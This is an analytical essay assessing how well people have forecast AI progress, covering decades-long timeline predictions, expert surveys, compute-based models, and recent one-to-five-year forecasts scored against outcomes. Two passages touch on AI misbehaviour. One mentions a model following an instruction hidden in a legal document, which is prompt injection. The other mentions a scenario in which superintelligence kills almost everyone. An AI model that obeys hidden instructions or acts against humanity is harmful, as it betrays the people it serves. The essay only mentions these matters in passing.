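The same thing seems to happen in more recent data. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, about half of the surveys gave later dates for AI and the rest roughly matched the statements. Overall, the survey dates were about a decade later. People who expect AI soon have more reason to announce it.

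### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

A larger collection of predictions should depend less on which forecasters are famous. Armstrong and Sotala used 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered from literature published since 1950 for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these, 95 included an estimate of when AI would match human abilities. Armstrong reduced each estimate to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year by which they thought it 50% likely if they gave one.

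The method involved a lot of judgment. AI Impacts points out that it could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

Armstrong and Sotala reported that predictions of when AI would arrive varied widely, and that experts quite commonly differed by fifty years. They also tested two jokes about the field. The first is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second, that AI is always about twenty years away, had more support. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 others (39%). They concluded that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts.

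That conclusion rested on a mistake. In *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, AI Impacts found that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. One column recorded how each forecaster had reached a date, and "expert authority" was one of the possible entries. This seems to have meant that an expert had relied on intuition, or that a non-expert had relied on experts. Experts who gave reasons went into the other group. Kurzweil, Good, Brooks and the roboticist Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups, so it isn't surprising that the groups looked alike. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that the error came to light because the data were public.

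Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecasters' line of work. Among researchers working on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% for more than 75. For other AI researchers, the figures were 27% and 23%. Futurists' predictions were closer to those of the AGI researchers, and people outside these three groups mostly expected a much longer wait. These differences don't show which group is right. They may only show that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to go and work on it.

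The clustering is weaker but still present, and it would seriously discredit the predictions if it meant that each generation repeats "twenty years." Forecasters converging on a real date should predict fewer years to go as time passes. AI Impacts removed duplicates and survey summaries from the collection, leaving 65 predictions, and found almost no relationship between when people made a prediction and how many years ahead they looked. But most of these predictions came within twenty years of one another, which left little time for the number of years to shrink.

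Armstrong and Sotala also thought it suspicious that 15 failed predictions showed the same pattern as the rest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only predictions with fairly early dates could have failed by 2012. Someone who said in 1970 that AI would arrive in 2040, for example, could not yet have been wrong.

Their explanation for why such forecasts should be poor doesn't depend on the faulty column. People's judgment improves when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had ever found out. They also distinguish progress by "grind", meaning money and steady work, from progress that needs a new idea. Project managers can estimate grind fairly well, but few mathematicians will predict when someone will solve a famous open problem. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of progress AI requires has no grounds for a project manager's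 confidence.

### What 2,778 researchers said

Surveys avoid, or at least reduce, the selection bias that arises when predictions come only from people who choose to speak up. Grace and colleagues have asked AI researchers the same two questions in several rounds of surveys. The first is about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is about the full automation of labour, which concerns every *occupation* instead. Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption.

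Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the predicted dates for the two should be close together. The table shows when the combined answers reached a 50% chance of each.

| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
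| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes the gap look more sensible than it is. Grace and colleagues' first question was about every task, but the review describes it as being about doing "most human professions" as well as a typical person, which would be an easier milestone.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Different researchers answered the two questions, but the survey assigned them at random, so this can't explain it. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, people had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons and two other jobs, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate probably leads people to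 give a later date. If so, it isn't obvious which answer to trust, since the people who gave the later date had arguably thought harder about the question.

A smaller change that also affected the forecasts was whether researchers gave the year by which the chance would reach 50% or the chance for fixed years, such as 20 or 50 years ahead. For all tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second.

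The answers also changed a lot between surveys. The date for all tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. The date for all occupations moved 28 years later, then 48 years earlier. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and an earlier date was a reasonable response to it. But a 48-year shift in a little over a year suggests that few people had a firm estimate before. AI Impacts has since published a 2024 survey. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, its summary of the results, describes the researchers' view of advanced AI as "sooner than we thought".

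Quoting a single year from these surveys is therefore misleading. A re-analysis of the 2023 answers, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combines the two questions and recommends reporting a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is much closer to what the surveyed researchers said than the single year 2047.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a different panel, surveyed in spring 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at up to five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and expected this agreement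 in 2050 if it happens by then. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the even-odds date to around 2057.

This milestone should be easier to reach than doing every task better and more cheaply, because it leaves out physical work and permits higher costs. Yet the 2026 panel predicted a later date for it than the 2023 researchers did for the harder milestone, even after more than two years of rapid progress. The panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, which may explain some of the difference but probably not all of it.

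### Estimating dates from computing power

Some forecasters have tried to replace intuition with a calculation. In its simplest form, the method needs an estimate of how much computation the brain performs, $R$, and the amount that a given sum of money buys today, $C$. If the amount doubles every $d$ years, the money will buy a brain's worth after:

$$t = d \log_2\left(\frac{R}{C}\right)$$

The predicted date depends on the logarithm of the brain's estimated computation, so a large error in the estimate moves the date relatively little. With a doubling time of 18 months, a tenfold overestimate makes the date only five years later.

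In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10 trillion operations a second. He compared the retina with computer programs that also detected edges and movement, then scaled up to the whole brain. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Both came early. Virginia Tech built such a supercomputer for about $5 million in 2003, and by 2017 a $699 graphics card could do roughly 11 trillion operations a second.

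Neither machine was close to being as intelligent as a person. By the late 1990s Moravec had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, and he wrote in a 1998 article that "the required hardware will be available in cheap machines in the 2020s". This was also about right. In his 1999 book *Robot*, he predicted robots with human-level intelligence by around 2040, so he now allowed more time between having the hardware and learning how to build human-level intelligence with it.

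Kurzweil made a similar calculation in 1999 but estimated that the brain performs 20,000 trillion operations a second, 200 times Moravec's revised figure. He expected a $1,000 computer to match that speed by 2019. A graphics card at about that price performed roughly 13 trillion in 2019, so his forecast was too high by a factor of more than a thousand.

Moravec's hardware forecasts were impressively accurate for predictions made 20 to 40 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala suggest that such trends can last because they are hard to disrupt. They could think of few changes to history that would have broken Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, besides the loss of the market economy or a major catastrophe. But they also note that many people predict AI will arrive because computers will match the brain, without arguing that no new ideas are needed.

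Ajeya Cotra tried to fill that gap in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a system, not just run it, because a brain-sized program is no use until it has learned something. The report's estimates range from about 10²⁴ operations, the computation a human brain performs while growing up (10¹⁵ a second for 10⁹ seconds), to about 10⁴¹, the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra gave about two-thirds of the weight to estimates in between, which are based on how much training a neural network of roughly the brain's capacity would need.

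The forecast then projected when someone could afford each amount of computation, given cheaper hardware, more efficient algorithms and growing budgets. It put the chance of transformative AI by about 2050 at 50%.

Cotra's lowest and highest estimates of the computation required differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. On Cotra's assumptions about hardware and algorithms, each factor of ten takes roughly four years to overcome if spending stays the same, so the range spans about 70 years and the median depends heavily on how Cotra weighted the estimates. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. This is 20 times the computation of a human childhood, Cotra's lowest estimate, but GPT-4 did not bring about change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra had given that estimate only 5% of the weight and had adjusted it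 upwards.

In 2022, Cotra moved the median from about 2050, the figure given two years earlier, to about 2040. This was partly because Cotra now thought that AI able to automate AI research might be enough to set off the wider transformation, and that it might need less training than a system that could do everything. The ten-year shift came mostly from reconsidering the inputs, which shows how much the calculation depended on judgment.

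More recent models keep this structure but don't base the compute requirement on the brain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how much effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) an AI company needs before it would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The first version of the group's model set this requirement by extrapolating from the length of programming task that AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this a huge weakness, because nobody knows what length of task would be enough, and they added estimates based on programmers' productivity and company revenue.

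The forecast dates depend on this unknown requirement. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the change partly to faster measured progress and partly to Kokotajlo's decision that AI would need to handle tasks that take a person one year, not three. By November, the group's forecasters all expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows things down.

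These dates have moved earlier, whereas Moravec's moved later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most forecasts of the previous 18 months were too slow, so there was good reason to revise them. But revising them involved a new guess about how much computation is enough, and Moravec's accurate hardware forecasts are no evidence that anyone can guess this correctly.

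## Forecasts of AI progress one to five years ahead

Defenders of the near-term view can accept that most decades-long predictions about AI went badly, because they argue that specialists do better over a few years. Until recently, there was little evidence to test this claim. Since late 2024, several groups have collected forecasts about AI one to five years ahead, and some of these can now be compared with what happened.

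### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and surveys its members every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that they sought prominent people policymakers would be most likely to consult. They recruited 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Narayanan, who criticizes basing policy on extinction probabilities, co-wrote the paper.

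For many questions, panelists give a low, a middle and a high figure. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median expert gives a middle figure of 18% and a low figure of 9%, meaning a 75% chance that the share will be at least 9%. Panelists also explain their reasoning and typically spend 44 minutes on a survey. They take much more care than Tetlock's forecasters did in the 1990s, who spent about a minute per country.

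The experts disagree widely. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in the forecasts to differences between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. Knowing which expert to believe would therefore remove only about half of the variation.

The institute misreported one of its early results. It described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would say at that point that each description best matched what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The experts' average answer for this scenario was 23%, and the institute reported that as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote isn't a forecast that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. After critics pointed this out, the institute changed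 its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

Critics also objected to the slow scenario, in which robots make coffee in some homes and AI handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Anyone who expected less progress could only pick this scenario as the closest match.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

The Forecasting Research Institute's second survey, which closed on 15 September 2025, included a question on whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert in *Wave 2* (2025) gave a 10% chance of this happening by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

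Fourteen months later, on 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that is more than 150 years old. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies that the proof is correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

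Claude played a large part in this. Alpöge describes choosing which ideas to combine and guiding the early work, then writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". By September, AI had also resolved another of the seven problems, about the equations of fluid flow.

A 10% event should happen one time in ten, so the experts were not necessarily badly wrong. They were also forecasting something slightly different, because the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, noticed that a solution would have to appear before the end of 2025 to count by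 2027. He put the probability of a solution counting by 2027 at 2%.

The scoring will therefore be rather perverse. If the 2027 question resolves as "no", the median expert's forecast of 10% will get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, and Mayland's 2% will get an even better 0.0004. Someone who predicted the November 2026 proof but overlooked the two-year rule and answered 90% would score 0.81.

Even the 2030 question could resolve as "no", since a solution would have to be in print by the end of 2028. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute says Alpöge's announcement has "enormous historic significance", but it expects the path to human understanding to be arduous and defends taking its time over the evaluation. The only earlier prize took more than seven years to award.

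So the medians combine a forecast about mathematics with one about prize rules, and the two can't be separated afterwards. The experts' written reasons are more informative. Those who gave low probabilities because of the two-year rule were right about the rule. Others made arguments that held up for about a year. They said that AI would need entirely new architectures, or that it could only apply known techniques to easy problems, and one cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

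Many of the more optimistic experts relied on a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. The first AI solution came after about 20 months, only slightly later than he had suggested. But trusting the heads of AI companies was not a reliable approach. In December 2024, Elon Musk had called it "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, and it did not.

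Small changes in the question matter a lot. On the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035 for an AI system to solve one of the problems independently and have the solution published in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge's proof would not count because a person guided the work.

### A year's progress in three weeks

METR measures AI progress by giving models software tasks and comparing the results with how long the tasks take skilled people. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it can complete with 80% success. ("Horizon" here means the length of a task, not how far ahead someone is forecasting.)

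In LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked respondents to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

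Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months over the remaining eight months of 2026. That matches METR's estimate of the average pace from 2019 to early 2025, so the experts' forecast was a sensible continuation of the trend. But most of the growth they expected by December arrived in under three weeks. Part of the problem was that the 1.5-hour figure was already somewhat out of date when panelists saw it, because METR can only test a model after a company has built it.

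The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. The median expert expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. At the pace implied by the experts' own forecast for 2026, AI would reach eight hours by autumn 2027, even starting from the old figure of 1.5 hours. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply, or they may have extrapolated a trend for one question and used intuition for the other.

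In the same survey, the panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does. On the same condition, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, so the overall chance by 2039 is only about 20%. The rapid result from METR doesn't refute this, because the institute's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and long software tasks are a small part of that. Still, the panel underestimated progress over just three weeks, which gives reason to doubt its forecast for the next thirteen years.

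The experts have come to expect a somewhat larger impact from AI. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, panelists twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small, given that events in those nine months surprised many people.

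### What 421 people expected of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, which explains AI to general readers, surveyed 421 forecasters on how AI would progress in 2025. It recruited them mostly through social media and a newsletter. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, generally five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, decades earlier than the researchers in Grace and colleagues' surveys did.

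Epoch AI compared the forecasters' median predictions with the actual outcomes. The starting scores below include OpenAI's o3 results, which some early forecasters did not have.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
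| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Epoch AI considers the benchmark forecasts mostly accurate. That is fair for RE-Bench and FrontierMath but generous for the others. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecaster expected the score to rise 16 points above o3's, but it rose only 9. The forecasts were 13 points too low for OSWorld and 20 points too low for Cybench. Some forecasters underestimated Cybench scores because they thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish results that made their models look dangerous.

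The forecasts missed by more on revenue, predicting little more than half of what three companies would be earning twelve months later, even though the forecasters were among the people most enthusiastic about near-term AI. The starting figure was out of date, since OpenAI's part of it dated from August 2024, and Epoch AI calculates that the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling that total, at the high end of the growth rates forecasters were using, gives only $19.2 billion, while actual revenue grew almost fivefold in a year.

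The contrast between benchmark and revenue forecasts arises partly because benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, while revenue has no upper limit. A forecaster who predicts a score of 88% can be at most 12 points too low. Someone could therefore have badly underestimated how fast the models would improve and still have come close on a benchmark where scores were near the maximum.

The forecasters did worse on questions about dangerous abilities. Their median forecasts gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same change for the models' ability to act autonomously, and a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high. All three happened. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three related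 questions are far too few to establish much. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category from its framework.

People who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 and people who expected this to happen later were about equally accurate in their forecasts for 2025. Although the two groups had very different views of the next decade, a year of evidence barely helped show which was right, so short-range results may not soon settle the long-range dispute.

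### Ten predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and came third in the AI Digest survey, made ten more concrete predictions in January 2026. Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five things by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of doing each of five harder versions. An early score appeared in August on Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

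AI had already finished a Pokémon game and got a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, both of which Cotra had considered likely. Cotra had given a 20% chance that AI would write a paper good enough for a top mathematics or computer science journal. AI had since proved enough new theorems that Cotra thought this prediction had come true in spirit, though AI might not be able to write the paper clearly enough. A coherent four-minute film seemed on track. But Cotra found no clear case of an AI agent organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and a wedding for 100 guests was a long way off.

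Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. But a well-calibrated forecaster should expect one of five 20% predictions to come true, as happened here, so the probabilities may have been better than Cotra judged. The score also depended on judgment calls, which Cotra made with a lot of help from two AI models.

### Two detailed scenarios

A scenario commits its writer to more than a few separate numerical forecasts would, because its events have to fit together. It is also very unlikely to be entirely right. If ten independent claims are each 80% likely, the chance that all of them come true is about 11%.

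Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, describes the following five years as realistically as Kokotajlo could. It predicted chatbots that were fun to talk to but erratic, then hype and arguments over whether the models really understood anything. It put the largest training run by 2024 at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is also Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, among the largest models released by then. The piece also predicted that developers would make agents by combining language models with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and that the age of the AI assistant would begin in 2026.

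That is a good description of what AI companies did, though some dates were off. Kokotajlo expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero played at about that level in 2022. The scenario's social claims are much harder to grade. In it, AI-assisted propaganda and censorship help split the internet into rival ideological territories. The internet was already partly divided in 2021, and how much of any later division AI caused is unclear.

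The success of *What 2026 Looks Like* is one reason *AI 2027* attracted so much attention. Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In their scenario, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at everything, exists by the end of that year. In one of the two endings, the superintelligence kills almost everyone. Kokotajlo and his co-authors did not claim that 2027 was certain, and his own median forecast for AGI at the time was 2028.

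The early numbers in *AI 2027* were somewhat too high. The scenario had the best model scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score at the end of the year was only 80.9%. When Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland graded the 2025 part of the scenario in early 2026, they found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative claims were on track. If everything continued at that pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive in spring 2028, a year later than in the scenario.

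Critics paid more attention to the forecasting model behind the dates. One version assumed that AI's time horizon on software tasks would keep doubling, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $d$ months, the total time for an unlimited number of doublings, including the first, is:

$$d\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{d}{1 - 0.9} = 10d$$

If the first doubling of task length takes five months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, AI would be able to handle tasks of unlimited length after 50 months, whether today's systems can manage tasks of one minute or one hour. Producing an early date almost regardless of how capable AI is now is a serious defect in a model that was supposed to extrapolate from present systems. The assumption of some acceleration could still be right, because AI that helps to build better AI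 would plausibly shorten the doublings, but there was little evidence for the figure of 10%.

The authors have since moved their dates in both directions. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for a milestone similar to the superhuman programmer had slipped to late 2029. In revisions during 2026, the group then moved its dates earlier again, reaching 2027 by November. They had reasonable grounds for each change, but their central date moved by about two years for a milestone they were forecasting only one to four years ahead.

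### Ability, use and consequences

AI's abilities don't always run ahead of its use, so forecasters can't apply a standard discount. Mayland compares abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. At the end of 2024, self-driving cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips. The median expert on the panel expected 7.3% in 2027, but Mayland expected 2.2%, because companies have to build the cars and win permission city by city. Their forecasts for 2030 were much closer, at 20% for the median expert and 17.3% for Mayland.

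Revenue doesn't fit this pattern. In its analysis of the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI quotes a popular remark that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the pessimists do, then points out that revenue grew faster than either group expected. Customers can start paying for a chatbot or a coding tool in an afternoon, without a factory or a licence. Organising a birthday party should be easy for the same reason, but Cotra could not find an AI agent that had done it.

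Slow procedures can make adoption easier to forecast in the short run. The panel's experts expected AI-discovered drugs to account for only 1.6% of the sales of recently approved US drugs in 2027, a forecast that looks fairly safe because drug approval usually takes many years. Their forecasts for 2040 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts expecting more than half of sales and another quarter expecting less than 10%. The two-year rule for the Millennium Prize similarly made the 2027 outcome nearly certain, regardless of what AI could do.

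Even the present level of use can be uncertain. When the panelists forecast the share of work hours that would be AI-assisted in 2030, the institute told them that the current share was about 2%. The economists who produced that figure later revised it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median forecast of 18% is therefore about nine times the original figure, but about four times the revised midpoint.

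Forecasts of social effects also depend on how people will react. The median expert on the panel expected US white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if past trends continued. An employment forecaster has to know what AI can do, how much employers use it and whether they respond by cutting staff or by taking on more work. Errors on two of these points could cancel out, so an accurate forecast would be weak evidence that the forecaster understood the process. In the AI Digest survey, people who considered AI the most important issue in the world expected the share of Americans naming technology as the country's top problem to increase fivefold, but it hardly changed.

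### How much protection a short horizon gives

A year is a short time for a national economy, but it can be a long time for a quantity that doubles every few months. METR's 2025 study found that AI's time horizon on software tasks, measured at 50% success, had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every four months since 2024. Someone who chose the slower rate when the faster one was right would be too low after $\tau$ months by a factor of:

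$$2^{\tau\left(\frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{7}\right)}$$

The forecast is off by a factor of 2.4 after one year, 5.9 after two and 86 after five. By contrast, underestimating an economy's growth by half a percentage point a year makes a forecast too low by a factor of only about 1.6 after a century. A one-year AI forecast can therefore be further off than a hundred-year forecast of something that changes slowly.

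The same mistake seems much less alarming when expressed as an error in dates. A level of ability expected in 12 months would arrive in about seven, and one expected in five years would arrive in a little under three. A school deciding whether to revise its homework rules this year or next can tolerate a five-month error. A government that needs two years to train inspectors would seem to have plenty of warning from the five-year forecast, but if the faster rate is right, the inspectors will be ready only about ten months before they are needed.

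Near-term analysts of AI have earned some trust, particularly for benchmarks with a clear trend and for processes with fixed delays. They have not shown that forecasting only a few years ahead avoids large errors. But a short horizon reliably lets people correct forecasts quickly, which helps those who can change their plans as fast as the evidence arrives. METR's result showed within three weeks that the panel's forecast for 2026 was probably too low, whereas nobody could correct the forecast Simon made in 1965 as clearly until 1985.

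## Whether specialists or generalists judge AI's future better

The near-term view also depends on the claim that specialists in current AI systems are the best judges of AI's future, and that outsiders have nothing to add. To test this claim, we first need to know what AI specialists are experts in.

### Three kinds of expertise

A forecast about AI can draw on knowledge of present systems, skill at forecasting, and knowledge of how technologies change societies, but few people have all three.

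Suppose the question is whether most countries will let AI systems decide criminal cases without a human judge by 2150. An AI engineer can explain why a model might follow an instruction that a lawyer has hidden in a document, and say whether that weakness looks fixable. A skilled forecaster would first define "most countries" and "decide", then look for a reference class, such as legal reforms that spread around the world. More than half of all countries have abolished the death penalty, nearly all of them since 1945, so legal change on this scale can happen within a century.

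A legal historian would know that courts adopt some technologies much faster than others. An English jury convicted a burglar on fingerprint evidence in 1902, a year after Scotland Yard opened its fingerprint bureau. But Parliament banned photography in courts in 1925, and broadcasters could not film a sentencing in an English Crown Court until 2022, although suitable cameras had existed for decades.

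Engineers' knowledge probably matters most for a forecast about 2027, and much of it will be out of date by 2150. This doesn't make historians the best judges of 2150, because the expectation that AI will spread as cameras did is also a claim about AI.

### When experience leads to good judgment

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who correctly sensed danger in a burning building before they could say why, while Kahneman had studied confident professionals who predicted badly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough for the available cues to indicate what will happen and the expert has learned those cues through long practice with feedback. A regular environment can still involve chance, as in poker, where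 players don't know the next card but the odds are the same in every game.

A question about next year's score on a programming benchmark comes fairly close to meeting both conditions. Scores have followed rough trends, companies release new models every few months, and forecasters soon learn whether they were right. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of this kind from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. By the second year the experts had improved, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. This suggests that feedback helps most when people know the subject well enough to learn from it, though two years is a short test.

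Other one-year questions are harder. Someone forecasting whether banks will cut staff because of AI will get an answer within a year, but past cases may be a poor guide if the banks are using tools that did not exist the year before.

The feedback condition fails completely for questions about the next hundred years, because nobody lives long enough to learn from a series of century-long forecasts. Even a forty-year career is too short for two consecutive 25-year forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, cite "slow accuracy feedback" as one reason ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or permanent collapse.

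Superforecasters have had plenty of feedback, but mostly on questions that closed within months. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) adds that they are the most accurate 1.5% of a group of volunteers and that tournament questions are much tidier than real decisions.

Kahneman and Klein also observed that professionals can have real expertise in one part of their work and none in another. An AI researcher may become very good at sensing that a training run is going wrong, because problems with a run soon become apparent. The researcher learns nothing about unemployment in 2050 from that practice, yet may feel equally certain of both judgments.

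These conditions apply to intuition, so they don't rule out long-range calculations that other people can check. Moravec's hardware forecasts held up well without such practice. But the most important inputs to forecasts of human-level AI, such as how much computation it requires, have usually come from intuition.

### One big idea or many

In his Expert Political Judgment project, Tetlock found that how people reasoned predicted their accuracy better than their profession or experience did. Using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's labels, he called people "hedgehogs" if they explained most events with one big idea, and "foxes" if they combined many ideas, noticed where those ideas conflicted and were readier to change their minds. Foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialty, apparently because knowing more helped them build a stronger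 case for what they already believed.

This is a problem for the near-term view, because specialist knowledge can make a forecast worse. But outsiders can be hedgehogs too, relying on one big idea such as "more computing power will solve every problem in AI" or "new technologies always take fifty years to matter."

Foxes can underestimate the chance of dramatic change. Hedgehogs raise more false alarms, but they sometimes give a high probability to a change that does happen. In 2022, a forecaster who reasoned like a fox, balancing the rapid progress of language models against AI's long history of disappointments, would probably have expected too little progress over the next three years. Tetlock's evidence also comes mostly from political forecasts one to five years ahead. It is a good reason to ask how a forecaster reached a conclusion, but it doesn't show whose forecasts for 2150 to trust.

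### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest direct comparison of the two groups was the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. They answered 59 questions, many covering several dates.

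According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants in the tournament first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the members argued and forecast again. In a fourth stage, they read another team's summary of its arguments and could revise their forecasts once more. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations as well as for accuracy. For dates after 2030, when accuracy would take too long to check, they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

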